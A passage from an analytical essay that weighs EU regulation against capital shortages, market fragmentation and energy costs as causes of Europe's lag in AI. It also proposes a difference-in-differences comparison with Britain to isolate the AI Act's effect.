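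The timing supports Bradford, because Europe's productivity began to fall behind in the mid-1990s, more than twenty years before the GDPR applied. The GDPR and the AI Act therefore cannot explain Draghi's own example from the first phase of the digital revolution, though older laws may have contributed. He and Bradford also disagree less than they seem to. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Draghi complained of around 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators, but he also gave a great deal of space to capital, energy and the single market.

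Capital probably matters most for building large models. According to Draghi's 2024 report, the EU raised 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% for the United States and 40% for China. A developer that needs billions of dollars for chips will struggle to raise the money in Europe under any law.

A divided market hurts smaller companies more. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that barriers between EU countries were equivalent to a tariff of 44% on goods and 110% on services. These figures are less certain than they look, because the IMF infers the barriers from how little European countries trade with each other, and language and habit explain some of the missing trade. For example, a program that ranks Italian CVs will need work before it can rank Finnish ones, regardless of EU policy.

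Energy prices, one of Carnevale Maffè's main explanations, seem less important for training. European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, according to Draghi's report. But *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), by Ben Cottier and colleagues, puts energy at 2% to 6% of the cost of developing a leading model. Tripling the electricity price would therefore raise the total by 4% to 12%, a small part of the gap in the table. Energy matters more for data centres that serve millions of users every day. His point about old grids may be stronger, since a data centre cannot run without a grid connection.

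The EU's own diagnosis is similarly broad. According to a note by Umbria's regional council (Consiglio regionale dell'Umbria, 2025), the EU's 2025 action plan has five priorities: computing infrastructure, access to good data, adoption, skills, and simpler rules with help for companies applying the AI Act.

However, regulation can contribute to the causes Bradford identifies. If investors hold back because they expect the AI Act to be costly, their reluctance appears in the statistics as a shortage of capital. But that effect cannot explain why European venture capital was already scarce before the Commission proposed the Act.

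### How to tell the AI Act's effect from the older gap

Comparing Europe with the United States before and after the AI Act would not settle whether the Act does harm, because American investment has boomed for reasons unrelated to it. A better comparison would be between the Act's own categories. If the high-risk duties do harm, hiring and credit-scoring software should do worse than software for planning deliveries, which faces few duties.

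Britain would make a useful control. It also has expensive electricity and much less venture capital than the United States, but it is outside the EU. A researcher could measure the change in investment in both kinds of software in both places, and estimate the effect as:

(EU high-risk − EU other) − (UK high-risk − UK other)

In an invented example, investment in the EU falls by 30% for high-risk software and 20% for other software, while in Britain it falls by 15% and 10%. Investment in high-risk software therefore fell by 10 percentage points more than investment in other software in the EU, and by 5 points more in Britain, so the estimated effect of the Act is a loss of 5 points. Someone who looked only at high-risk software in the EU would have blamed the Act for the full 30%.

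The estimate would probably be too low, because British companies that sell in the EU must also comply, so the control group would also suffer some of the harm. The researcher would also need to check that the two kinds of software had followed similar trends before 2021.

In 2024 Apple held back AI features from European users and blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law. After a dispute with data protection authorities over training data, Meta also withheld a model that could process images as well as text, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Both cases support the view that European regulation can delay AI products, but neither is good evidence about the AI Act.

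The Digital Omnibus makes it possible to test whether fear of the high-risk duties has kept investors away, even before those duties start. If it has, investment in European start-ups working on hiring and credit scoring should have risen once the Commission proposed the delay, and faster than investment in other European software. If nothing changed, either investors were not much worried about the duties or they thought the delay was too short to matter.
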